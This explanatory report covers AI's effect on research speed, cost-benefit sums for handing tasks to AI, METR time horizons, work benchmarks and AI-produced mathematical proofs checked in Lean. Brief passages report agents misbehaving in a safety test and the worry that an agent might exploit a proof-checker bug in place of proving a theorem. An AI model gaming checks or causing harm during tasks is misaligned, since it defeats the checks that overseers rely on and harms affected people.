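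All of these limits except the physical laws can loosen with time. A laboratory might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or physicists might build a bigger accelerator. Amodei therefore expects intelligence to run into these limits at first and gradually find ways around them.

Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. The drug trend is known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Drug costs rose during decades when computers improved and laboratory screening got faster, so better tools alone evidently do not ease every constraint on a field.

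Amodei's list is a good way to find the obstacles in a field, but it doesn't show how much each one matters, which a model can help to judge.

### Putting numbers on the bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) His model depends on three quantities:

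- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do. Machines include microscopes as well as AI.
- C is the machines' cost advantage: how many times more work a dollar buys from a machine than from a person, averaged over the machines' tasks. At C = 1 the two cost the same.
- θ (theta) is the strength of the bottlenecks, and is always below 0. The further below 0 it is, the more the slowest tasks determine the result.

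θ determines how far good results on some tasks can make up for poor results on others. At θ = 1, overall progress is an ordinary average, like an exam mark, in which a brilliant answer makes up for a bad one. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which stays close to the low values. As θ falls towards minus infinity, overall progress comes to depend only on the slowest task, just as a rocket without an engine can't fly however good its electronics are.

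Jones's central equation gives the fastest progress that a fixed budget can buy:

rate = k·D ÷ [γ·(μ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ)·(w/H)^(θ/(θ−1))]^((θ−1)/θ)

D is the budget, and k stands for everything that doesn't depend on who does the work. A unit of work costs μ/M from a machine (its price divided by its productivity) and w/H from a person (the wage divided by productivity), so C is w/H divided by μ/M. If people do everything, γ is 0 and the whole bracket, with its outer power, reduces to w/H. Dividing the general rate by this all-human rate cancels k and D, and leaves the speed-up over all-human research on the same budget:

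speed-up = [γ·C^(−θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ)]^(−(θ−1)/θ)

At θ = −1 this simplifies to 1 ÷ [γ/√C + (1−γ)]². If machines have a hundredfold cost advantage, √C is 10. When they do half the tasks, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5)², or about 3.3. An infinite cost advantage would remove the 0.05 but raise the speed-up only to 4. When they do 90% of the tasks, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.1)², or about 28, with a ceiling of 100.

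With the strictest possible bottlenecks, the formula becomes 1 ÷ [γ/C + (1−γ)], and the same two cases give about 2 and 9. The formula has the same form as Amdahl's law in computing, the rule that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the speed of the whole.

| Share of tasks automated | Cost advantage | Speed-up at θ = −1 | Speed-up with the strictest bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
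| 50% | 4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 100 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 28 | 9.2 |
| 90% | Unlimited | 100 | 10 |

Extending machines to more research tasks can matter far more than making them better at the tasks they already do. At θ = −1, machines with a hundredfold advantage on half the tasks speed research up 3.3 times. Making them another hundred times better raises the speed-up to 3.9, while extending them to just 60% of tasks raises it to 4.7. Skill matters more once machines do most of the tasks. A fourfold advantage on 90% of tasks gives exactly the same speed-up as a hundredfold advantage on half of them, but raising that fourfold advantage to a hundredfold takes the speed-up from 3.3 to 28. At C = 1 there is no speed-up at any share, because the machines replace people at the same cost.

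*AI in Research & Development*, a talk Jones (2026) gave at the San Francisco Fed, presents a simpler calculation in which perfecting half the tasks only doubles progress. The formula gives a factor of 4 because it also allows for the laboratory moving its budget. When machines do half the tasks for almost nothing, the laboratory can spend twice as much on the people doing the other half, which doubles progress again. A laboratory that buys AI but doesn't reassign its staff should expect progress only to double.

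### Where the numbers come from

An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It appeared to be below 0 in all of them, and was about −1 in the median field. The estimates are based on how results varied with the people on a team, so they may not apply to machines. As a rough check, Jones suggests asking whether one mistake can ruin a project, and whether progress sped up sharply when some important task became vastly easier. In his own field, economics, a computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding hasn't grown nearly as fast.

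Jones assumes that machines now do half of research tasks and that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. At θ = −1, those figures imply a cost advantage of 4, which already makes research 1.8 times as fast as all-human research. Dividing the speed-ups in the table by 1.8 therefore gives a future system's speed-up over today's laboratories. The 28 becomes about 16, and the 3.3 becomes 1.9.

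On the same assumptions, making machines infinitely good at everything they now do would speed research up 2.25 times. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on telescopes, buildings and materials, research would speed up 1.44 times. That would still raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. Over 150 years, living standards would then rise to about 50 times their starting level, instead of about 15 times.

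However clever AI is, it cannot produce a tenfold acceleration, Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, until it takes over about half of the tasks that people now do. If it takes over 80%, machines need to become only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that threshold. The six tasks out of 14 that Erdil and Barnett count for a medical scientist would fall just short of half, if every task counts equally.

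Benchmarks could provide better estimates for a given field. Jones's example is PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers split the work into 8,316 separately marked tasks. The best system at the time completed 21% of them, which gives a first value of γ for this kind of work. Comparing the costs of AI and people on those tasks would give C, and deliberately varying how well different tasks are done would give θ.

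Ordinary benchmark scores are less helpful because they average the marks, as an exam does. A score of 98% is excellent in an exam, but a fault in the other 2% of a rocket can destroy it. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the job. Liang calculates that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The model gives only the initial speed-up, which may fade if discoveries get harder to make as a field advances. It also measures progress per dollar rather than per year, which matters more here because a laboratory can't shorten a five-year trial by spending the savings on it.

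### Two fields compared

Finding mathematical proofs does well at every stage of the assessment. There are endless possible arguments to try, many existing proofs to learn from, and success is clearly defined. The Lean language lets a computer check each step of a proof, so checking is quick and reliable, and a system can try many proofs at once. The task lacks only Wei's fifth property, a way to rank solutions by quality, because a proof either works or doesn't. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean means what the mathematician intended, because Lean will also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

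Pure mathematics has no cells to grow or patients to recruit, and Jones cites it as a field in which thinking makes up nearly all the tasks. If AI does 90% of them with a hundredfold cost advantage, the speed-up over all-human work is 28-fold, or about 9-fold with the strictest bottlenecks. The assumed cost advantage is the weak point in this estimate. Tomašev and colleagues observe that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, took a large deployment of many of the most advanced models. If computing costs cut the advantage to fourfold, the speed-up drops to about 3-fold, so it makes sense to expect the biggest gains on problems that need less computing.

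Cancer drugs are harder to judge. The search space is vast, and researchers have good measures for some parts of the problem, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein. But binding is only one early step. Researchers must also identify the mutation behind the cancer, learn how the protein behaves in a living cell, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Jones expects AlphaFold to help, but not nearly enough to make cancer drug discovery ten times faster.

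Clinical trials, the final check on a drug, have almost none of Wei's properties. Oettl puts them at more than ten years and about $2 billion per drug, and Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for all of development. The supply of volunteers limits how many trials can run at once. The results are also noisy because, according to Amodei, the average cancer drug adds only a few months of life, which doctors have to weigh against serious side effects.

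If AI did half of the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, the model would give a 3.3-fold speed-up per dollar, or twofold with the strictest bottlenecks. The higher figure would undo about 15 years of rising drug costs. The gain in calendar time could be smaller. If finding a drug candidate takes five years and testing it takes ten, an AI that found the candidate instantly would cut the total from 15 years to ten, a speed-up of only 1.5 times.

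Oettl's framework would allow a much larger speedup. He multiplies the productivity of four stages (choosing a question, having an idea, designing a candidate and testing it), so a hundredfold gain in design would raise the total a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with his observation, on the same slides, that AI has transformed drug design and the bottleneck has moved to the trials. Jones's averages fit that observation better.

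Amodei has a good reply, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Trials of a drug with a large effect need fewer patients, and regulators approve it faster, as they did with the Covid vaccines in nine months. AI might also screen out likely failures before they reach patients, so that more drugs would succeed even if each took as long as before. But Tomašev and colleagues argue that the more closely AI fits treatments to individual patients, the fewer patients will qualify for each trial and the longer it will take to fill. New drugs also have to outperform a steadily improving set of existing ones.

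The forecast for cancer drugs depends mostly on whether AI can find drugs that work much better than today's, which only trials can show. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect AI to find candidate drugs much faster, but to speed up the arrival of approved treatments much less.

### What the method leaves out

A field that AI speeds up may not be a valuable one. Jones's model works for any outcome, and he suggests converting progress into money or years of healthy life before comparing fields. Tomašev and colleagues object that not everything reduces to economic value. Slow progress in other fields can also be a bottleneck, since someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease. To lengthen lives a great deal, AI would have to speed up work on many diseases, and those with the slowest progress would limit the total gain.

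The method also does not account for misuse, and may even favour it. An attack on software is about as easy to check as a repair, so the features that make a field promising apply to both. In his talk, Jones worries that AI could help people hack the financial system or build biological weapons. Griffin and colleagues add that it is hard to specify dangerous scientific knowledge in advance, because much of it also has good uses.

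Who benefits depends on things outside the research. Companies facing competition tend to pass savings on to customers, but a company with a patent can keep its price high. New antibiotics often lack a profitable market, however quickly someone discovers them. If trials keep recruiting too few patients from minority groups, running more trials will produce more drugs without good evidence of how well they work for those groups.

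## How to judge whether a task is worth handing over

Jones's model estimates the speed-up for a whole field of research. An employer usually makes smaller decisions, such as whether to let an AI system draft the monthly sales report or answer customers' emails. The answer depends on whether the system saves more time than people spend checking its work and fixing its mistakes.

### The break-even sum

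Suppose a person needs H hours to do a task unaided. If an AI system does it first, the person spends R hours checking each output, accepts a share a of the outputs and redoes the rest from scratch. Some of the accepted outputs turn out to be faulty. These make up a share q of all outputs, and each one costs L hours to put right. The average cost of a task with AI is then R + (1 − a)H + qL. Subtracting this from H gives the saving:

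expected saving = aH − R − qL

Suppose an analyst can write a market summary in six hours and check an AI's draft of one in an hour and a half. If half of the drafts are good enough to use, the AI saves an average of 0.5 × 6 − 1.5, or 1.5 hours per summary. But if 5% of all drafts pass the check with a serious error, and each error takes a week of work (40 hours) to fix, the firm spends an average of two more hours per summary and loses half an hour overall. The analyst might not notice the loss, because 19 out of 20 summaries cause no trouble. The firm breaks even when 3.75% of drafts pass the check with a serious error.

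If checking catches every fault, the system only has to succeed in more than R/H of its attempts, which is 25% here. A system that usually fails can therefore be worth using when checking is quick and reliable.

Customer service tasks are shorter and leave less room for error. Suppose a clerk takes ten minutes to answer an email and three to read an AI draft, sends 70% of the drafts as they are, and writes the other replies from scratch. That saves four minutes per email on average. If 1% of drafts go out with a promise that takes the company five hours to undo, the saving falls to one minute. At 2%, the company loses two minutes per email.

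More careful checking can help, but it takes time and leads to more rejections. In the analyst's case, an extra half-hour of checking saves at least as much time as it takes if it catches faults in at least another 1.5% of drafts, since each fault caught saves 40 hours of repairs but adds six hours of rewriting (0.5 ÷ 34 is about 1.5%). If a two-hour check caught four out of five faults, the half-hour loss would become a saving of about 20 minutes.

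H, R and a are easy to measure in a short trial, but q is not, because it depends on faults the checker missed. A trial of 100 emails with no serious fault is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and at that rate the losses from faults would be twice the clerk's saving. It helps to have a second person re-examine a sample of accepted outputs, and to wait long enough for complaints to arrive.

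The basic sum leaves out several things:

- Writing the instructions takes time, which belongs in R.
- A rejected draft may still make the rewrite faster.
- People make mistakes too, so the fair comparison is with the faults they would have made themselves.
- The system's running costs are often small, but as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), some AI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents.

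The sum also assumes that somebody checks the output before it can do damage, but an agent that sends emails or edits customer records may do harm first. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports an internal safety test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The rate of bad outcomes was 2.4% for Astra and 22.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Rates should be lower in an ordinary office, where tasks aren't chosen to be difficult. Limiting what the agent can change would still do more to prevent harm than checking the finished work, which cannot undo damage.

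### How long a task can the system handle?

Before running a trial, an employer may want a rough idea of how likely the system is to succeed. One guide is the system's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed using a 50% success rate.

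METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the ones who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to show how the agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

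The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon is also an average, and success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a recurring task can therefore learn more from having the AI try it a few times than from the average.

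A model's horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%.

These figures are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave the same 12-hour estimate for an older model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so Huxiu may have attached an earlier estimate to Astra. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally even for Opus, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

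The pair still works as an example. Two horizons are enough to draw METR's kind of curve. If T50 and T80 are the two horizons, the success rate on a task of length t is:

success rate = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/T50)^k], where k = ln 4 ÷ ln(T50/T80)

With horizons of 12 hours and 70 minutes, k is about 0.59. The curve then gives the following task lengths:

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
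| 60% | 6 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |

Which row to use depends on how much the employer can check. For the six-hour market summary, a 60% success rate would save 2.1 hours if the analyst caught every failure. If nobody checks, each failure loses time L, and handing the task over saves time only when L is less than H ÷ (1 − success rate). That limit is twice the task's own length at a 50% success rate, five times at 80%, and 20 times at 95%. A 50% horizon is therefore relevant to work that people check well, but unchecked work usually needs a much higher success rate.

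The bottom rows of the table are less trustworthy than the top ones. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A smooth curve is a poor guide in that range, which includes the last two rows. The finding also means that going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

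The long tasks have a different weakness, which is that most of their human times are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon reported as twelve hours could then be anywhere from five to 28 hours. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's chart is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of what it can do today.

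### Horizons inside AI companies

The largest disagreement is over whether these horizons carry over to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark projection for the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

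Part of this gap may come from the projection. The 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a general capability index, not measured by METR, and it is far above even the 70 minutes that Huxiu gives for Astra. When Naam matched models more closely, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Naam also discusses, in an addendum, the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If one task in five were impossible, a system that did all the others perfectly would only just reach the 80% level.

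Even so, these problems alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold. METR warns against applying its horizons to ordinary jobs. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new hire, and probably take longer than someone who knows the project. An employee who does in 30 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours has much less time to save. H in the break-even sum is the time of the person who would otherwise do the work.

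### Tests of paid work

Several benchmarks are designed to measure work closer to what employers pay for. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and OpenAI has released 220 of them. In 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work, and scores were improving at a roughly constant rate.

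*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents whole freelance projects and tests whether a client would accept the results. When the index launched, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Both papers date from autumn 2025, so the same generation of AI was near zero on this test of paid work and close to expert level on the other.

GDPval compares the quality of a single piece of work, such as a report, whereas the Remote Labor Index requires a finished project, which one missing or broken file can make unusable. Freelance projects also lean towards design, video and other visual work, so the 2.5% was never a good estimate for work such as bookkeeping. Both results are too old to show what current models can do. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test, when it launched the model, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

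Patwardhan and colleagues also analysed whether models with human oversight could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than unaided experts. Oversight matters because checking and redoing the AI's work soon take up most of the time. In the market summary example, even if the AI were free and instant and no faults got through, the analyst would still spend 1.5 hours checking each draft and six hours rewriting each of the half that were unacceptable. That averages 4.5 hours per summary, only 1.33 times as fast as working without the AI. Cutting the drafting time from ten minutes to ten seconds would hardly change this, but raising the share of acceptable drafts to 80% would reduce the average to 2.7 hours.

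OpenAI's Astra announcement has newer scores on three other tests. It lists AutomationBench under professional work, and Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0 under computer use.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |

The OSWorld result is the easiest to misread because it includes partial credit for tasks an agent doesn't finish. An agent that fills in seven of the ten fields on a form might earn most of the marks, but somebody still has to find the gaps and complete it. Astra fully completed at most 72.6% of the tasks, and may have completed considerably fewer. OpenAI also tested only tasks that work without internet access, which leaves out much of what people do on an office computer.

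Astra improved on Sol more in speed than in score. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while Sol took about 75. The shorter time is useful if someone is waiting for the result, but it saves little labour if nobody has to watch the task run.

Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, but the two models scored 91.5% and 90.4% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. A buyer who looked only at BrowseComp would see almost no reason to upgrade. All these scores are the best each model achieved at any effort setting, and OpenAI ran its own models in a research environment or through its programming interface. Someone using the ordinary product at a lower effort setting should expect somewhat worse results.

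A trial on an organisation's own work avoids many of these problems. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's general capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, and its employee standard is stricter than break-even, because a draft that would disappoint a manager can still save time if it is quick to fix. But the trial is good evidence that a model can lead the general rankings and still fall short of what a particular employer wants.

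### Clear and vague instructions

AI systems do best on tasks with precise instructions and a clear test of success. Wei argues that this is partly because training works best where answers are easy to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives choosing a research direction as an example of work where success is too vague or takes too long to appear.

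METR has started to test this kind of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest evaluations, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. One task asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks depend on the judgement of a small group of researchers, who may have particular tastes, but a lot of office work depends on taste too. For example, a manager's opinion of a strategy memo decides whether it gets used.

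Another reason is missing context. An employee who hears "do the usual report for Thursday" knows which report, who reads it and what went wrong last time. A benchmark has to put everything the system needs into the instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that giving models more context improved their results on GDPval, so writing a good brief is part of the work. An employer who copies the benchmark's success rate but not its careful briefs will overestimate a.

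METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. A program can pass every test and still be too messy for colleagues to maintain, and an accurate reply to a customer can make them angrier.

Vague instructions affect every part of the break-even calculation. The person accepts fewer outputs, takes longer to check each one because there is no agreed standard, and is more likely to miss a fault. Even a modest fall in quality can mean a task is no longer worth handing over. If checking the market summary took 2.5 hours instead of 1.5, and only 30% of drafts were acceptable, the firm would lose 42 minutes on each summary before counting any mistakes that got through.

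Systems can reduce this problem by asking questions. Huxiu describes an OpenAI demonstration in which two models were asked to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Answering one question at the start wastes much less time than rejecting a finished website. However, OpenAI chose the example, and an agent that asks too many questions can use up the time it was supposed to save.

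Success rates vary a lot even within one employer and one line of work. Udinmwen reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs (the long computations that produce new models) but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The overall success rate for research tasks of two to four hours was 46%, which would have been a bad guide to either. OpenAI's own account is titled *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026). The practical response for a manager is to calculate the break-even sum separately for each kind of task and hand over only the kinds that pass.

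### What happens in real workplaces

Some of the best evidence from actual use comes from customer service. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

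The break-even calculation suggests one reason for this difference. Reading the AI's suggestion takes a beginner and an expert about the same time, but the expert would have answered quickly anyway and has less to gain. The study covers one company and an early assistant, and current systems could do considerably better. A person still spoke to every customer, so the 15% doesn't measure what would happen if the company let the AI answer alone.

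Employment figures cover many more companies but are harder to interpret. Suppose call-centre employment fell worldwide as chatbots spread, but grew in one country that handles outsourced calls. Jobs there could grow even if the chatbots worked, because companies elsewhere might be using chatbots for simple calls and moving the rest to that country.

The two figures might also cover different jobs. One could include back-office staff, such as people who handle accounts, while the other includes only people who answer calls. If the growth figure came from an industry association, its interest in reporting growth would be a reason to check the number, not to dismiss it.

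Neither figure would show how well AI handles customers. Employment can fall because the AI is good, because a manager wrongly believes it is, or because demand drops for another reason, and it can rise because the AI failed or because cheaper service brought in more business. Huxiu mentions a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff, but growing companies may simply be the ones that can afford new technology. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected, which depends on a forecast of what would have happened without AI. A company would be better able to judge a handover by tracking how many customers have to call back, how many ask for a person, and how much it pays out because of wrong answers.

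The most extreme case is a business that AI runs by itself. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months under an AI manager. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without considering the consequences. Running a shop combines most of the difficulties in this section because the instructions are vague, the work never ends, and one bad decision affects the next before anybody checks it. But many new shops lose money under human owners too, so we can't tell from one shop, without a comparison, how much of the loss was the AI's fault. The unpaid rent is more informative than the $62,000 because rent was one of the few parts of the job with a clear amount and due date.

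## Mathematics, software and AI research

A computer can check much of the work in mathematics and programming within minutes or hours, whereas an AI shop manager can lose money for months before anybody checks its decisions. If Wei's verifier's law is roughly right, general-purpose systems should do best in these two fields. Their results in mathematics in autumn 2026 were extraordinary. The evidence from software is more mixed, and AI research is even harder to judge.

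### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and skip steps that a trained reader can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. That takes so many steps that people leave the checking to software called a proof assistant. Lean is the one mathematicians use most.

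In Lean, a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language, and Lean checks that each step follows from a definition, a rule of logic or something already proved. For example, suppose the user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Under the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The user therefore starts from a = r + r and b = s + s, chooses r + s as the number to be added to itself, and shows that a + b = (r + s) + (r + s). If the user had chosen r + r instead, the last equation wouldn't follow, and Lean would reject the proof and show which step failed.

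A small program called the kernel makes the final check of a proof. As long as the kernel accepts only valid proofs, errors by the AI that wrote the proof, or in most of the surrounding software, won't cause an invalid proof to be accepted.

An AI system using Lean writes a proof, reads the error messages, and repairs the proof or tries another route until the kernel accepts one. For a long theorem, the system can first break the problem into smaller statements and give them to separate agents. An agent can build on another's result without rereading the proof, because Lean has already checked it. Developers can also use whether Lean accepts a proof as the reward in training.

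With this loop, checking takes almost no effort and misses almost no faults, so handing over a task can break even at a very low success rate. A system that succeeds in one of every 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the distribution of the prime numbers to what mathematicians now call the zeta function. His hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

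On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version for a family of related functions. Alpöge published the argument as Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

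Nobody could read a proof of that length, so confidence in it depended entirely on the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof one day later, on four grounds:

- The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so experts had examined it before there was a proof to fit it to.
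- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the two.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The fourth ground became more important in 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that its author had never seen an agent try this unless somebody had asked it to. Breitner had still just built one of the checkers the community used, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

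In a separate check, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The list of axioms matters because a Lean proof can compile with a gap in it, and the gap then appears in the list as an extra assumption.

Alpöge chose the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the full problem. Claude then did most of the technical work, some of it in areas where Alpöge was not an expert. It is hard to tell how much his direction mattered, because nobody has published an attempt by the same model without his guidance.

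Five days later, Luke Sernau, some colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Six kernels accepted it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with help from several AI systems, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't yet have a complete explanation that a person could follow.

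### Open problems about algorithms

Linear programming means finding the best plan, such as the cheapest set of deliveries, when the cost and all the limits are simple weighted sums. Since Leonid Khachiyan's "ellipsoid method", mathematicians have known how to solve these problems in a reasonable number of steps, but that number could grow with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which means the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of variables and limits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

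OpenAI solved the other one on the same day. The limits in a linear program define a shape with flat faces, and the simplex method, a standard way to solve such programs, moves along the shape's edges from corner to corner. Warren Hirsch conjectured that in a shape with n faces in d dimensions, n − d steps are always enough to get from any corner to any other. For example, a cube has six faces in three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needs about 5% more steps. A weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, remained open. It allows the maximum number of steps to be given by any formula built from fixed powers of n and d. OpenAI disproved it by constructing shapes in which the number of steps needed grows faster than any such formula.

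Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, which concerns patterns in large collections of sets. OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled both conjectures. These results are better evidence of ability than a solution to an obscure problem would be, because organised groups of experts had publicly tried to answer the same questions and failed.

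Huiberts expects the Hirsch result to have limited relevance to real software. She has not read the proof, but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. The smallest shape in OpenAI's construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Practical versions of the simplex method also use tricks, such as slightly changing the limits, and Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that a method of this kind runs in polynomial time.

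We also don't know what the result cost. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time or how much its researchers steered the model. Without those figures, we can't calculate the machines' cost advantage in Jones's model.

The division of labour is clearer for minimum spanning trees. The problem is to connect every point in a network at the lowest total cost, given the cost of each possible link. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) on 23 November. Their non-random method takes time proportional to the size of the network. A randomised method had already achieved this, and the best earlier non-random one came extremely close, so the practical gain is probably small. Whether a non-random method could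 achieve it had been an open theoretical question for decades.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). The researchers then verified the argument carefully, simplified it and clarified it.

People also contribute by choosing the question, but that contribution is becoming less distinctive. *The Strong Secretary Conjecture is True for Linear Matroids* (Verdugo, 2026) solves a problem about picking the best items when they arrive one at a time and each decision is final. The proof came out of a conversation with GPT-6 Astra on 15 September. Two days later, while finishing the manuscript, Verdugo found that another group had just posted the same result using essentially the same approach.

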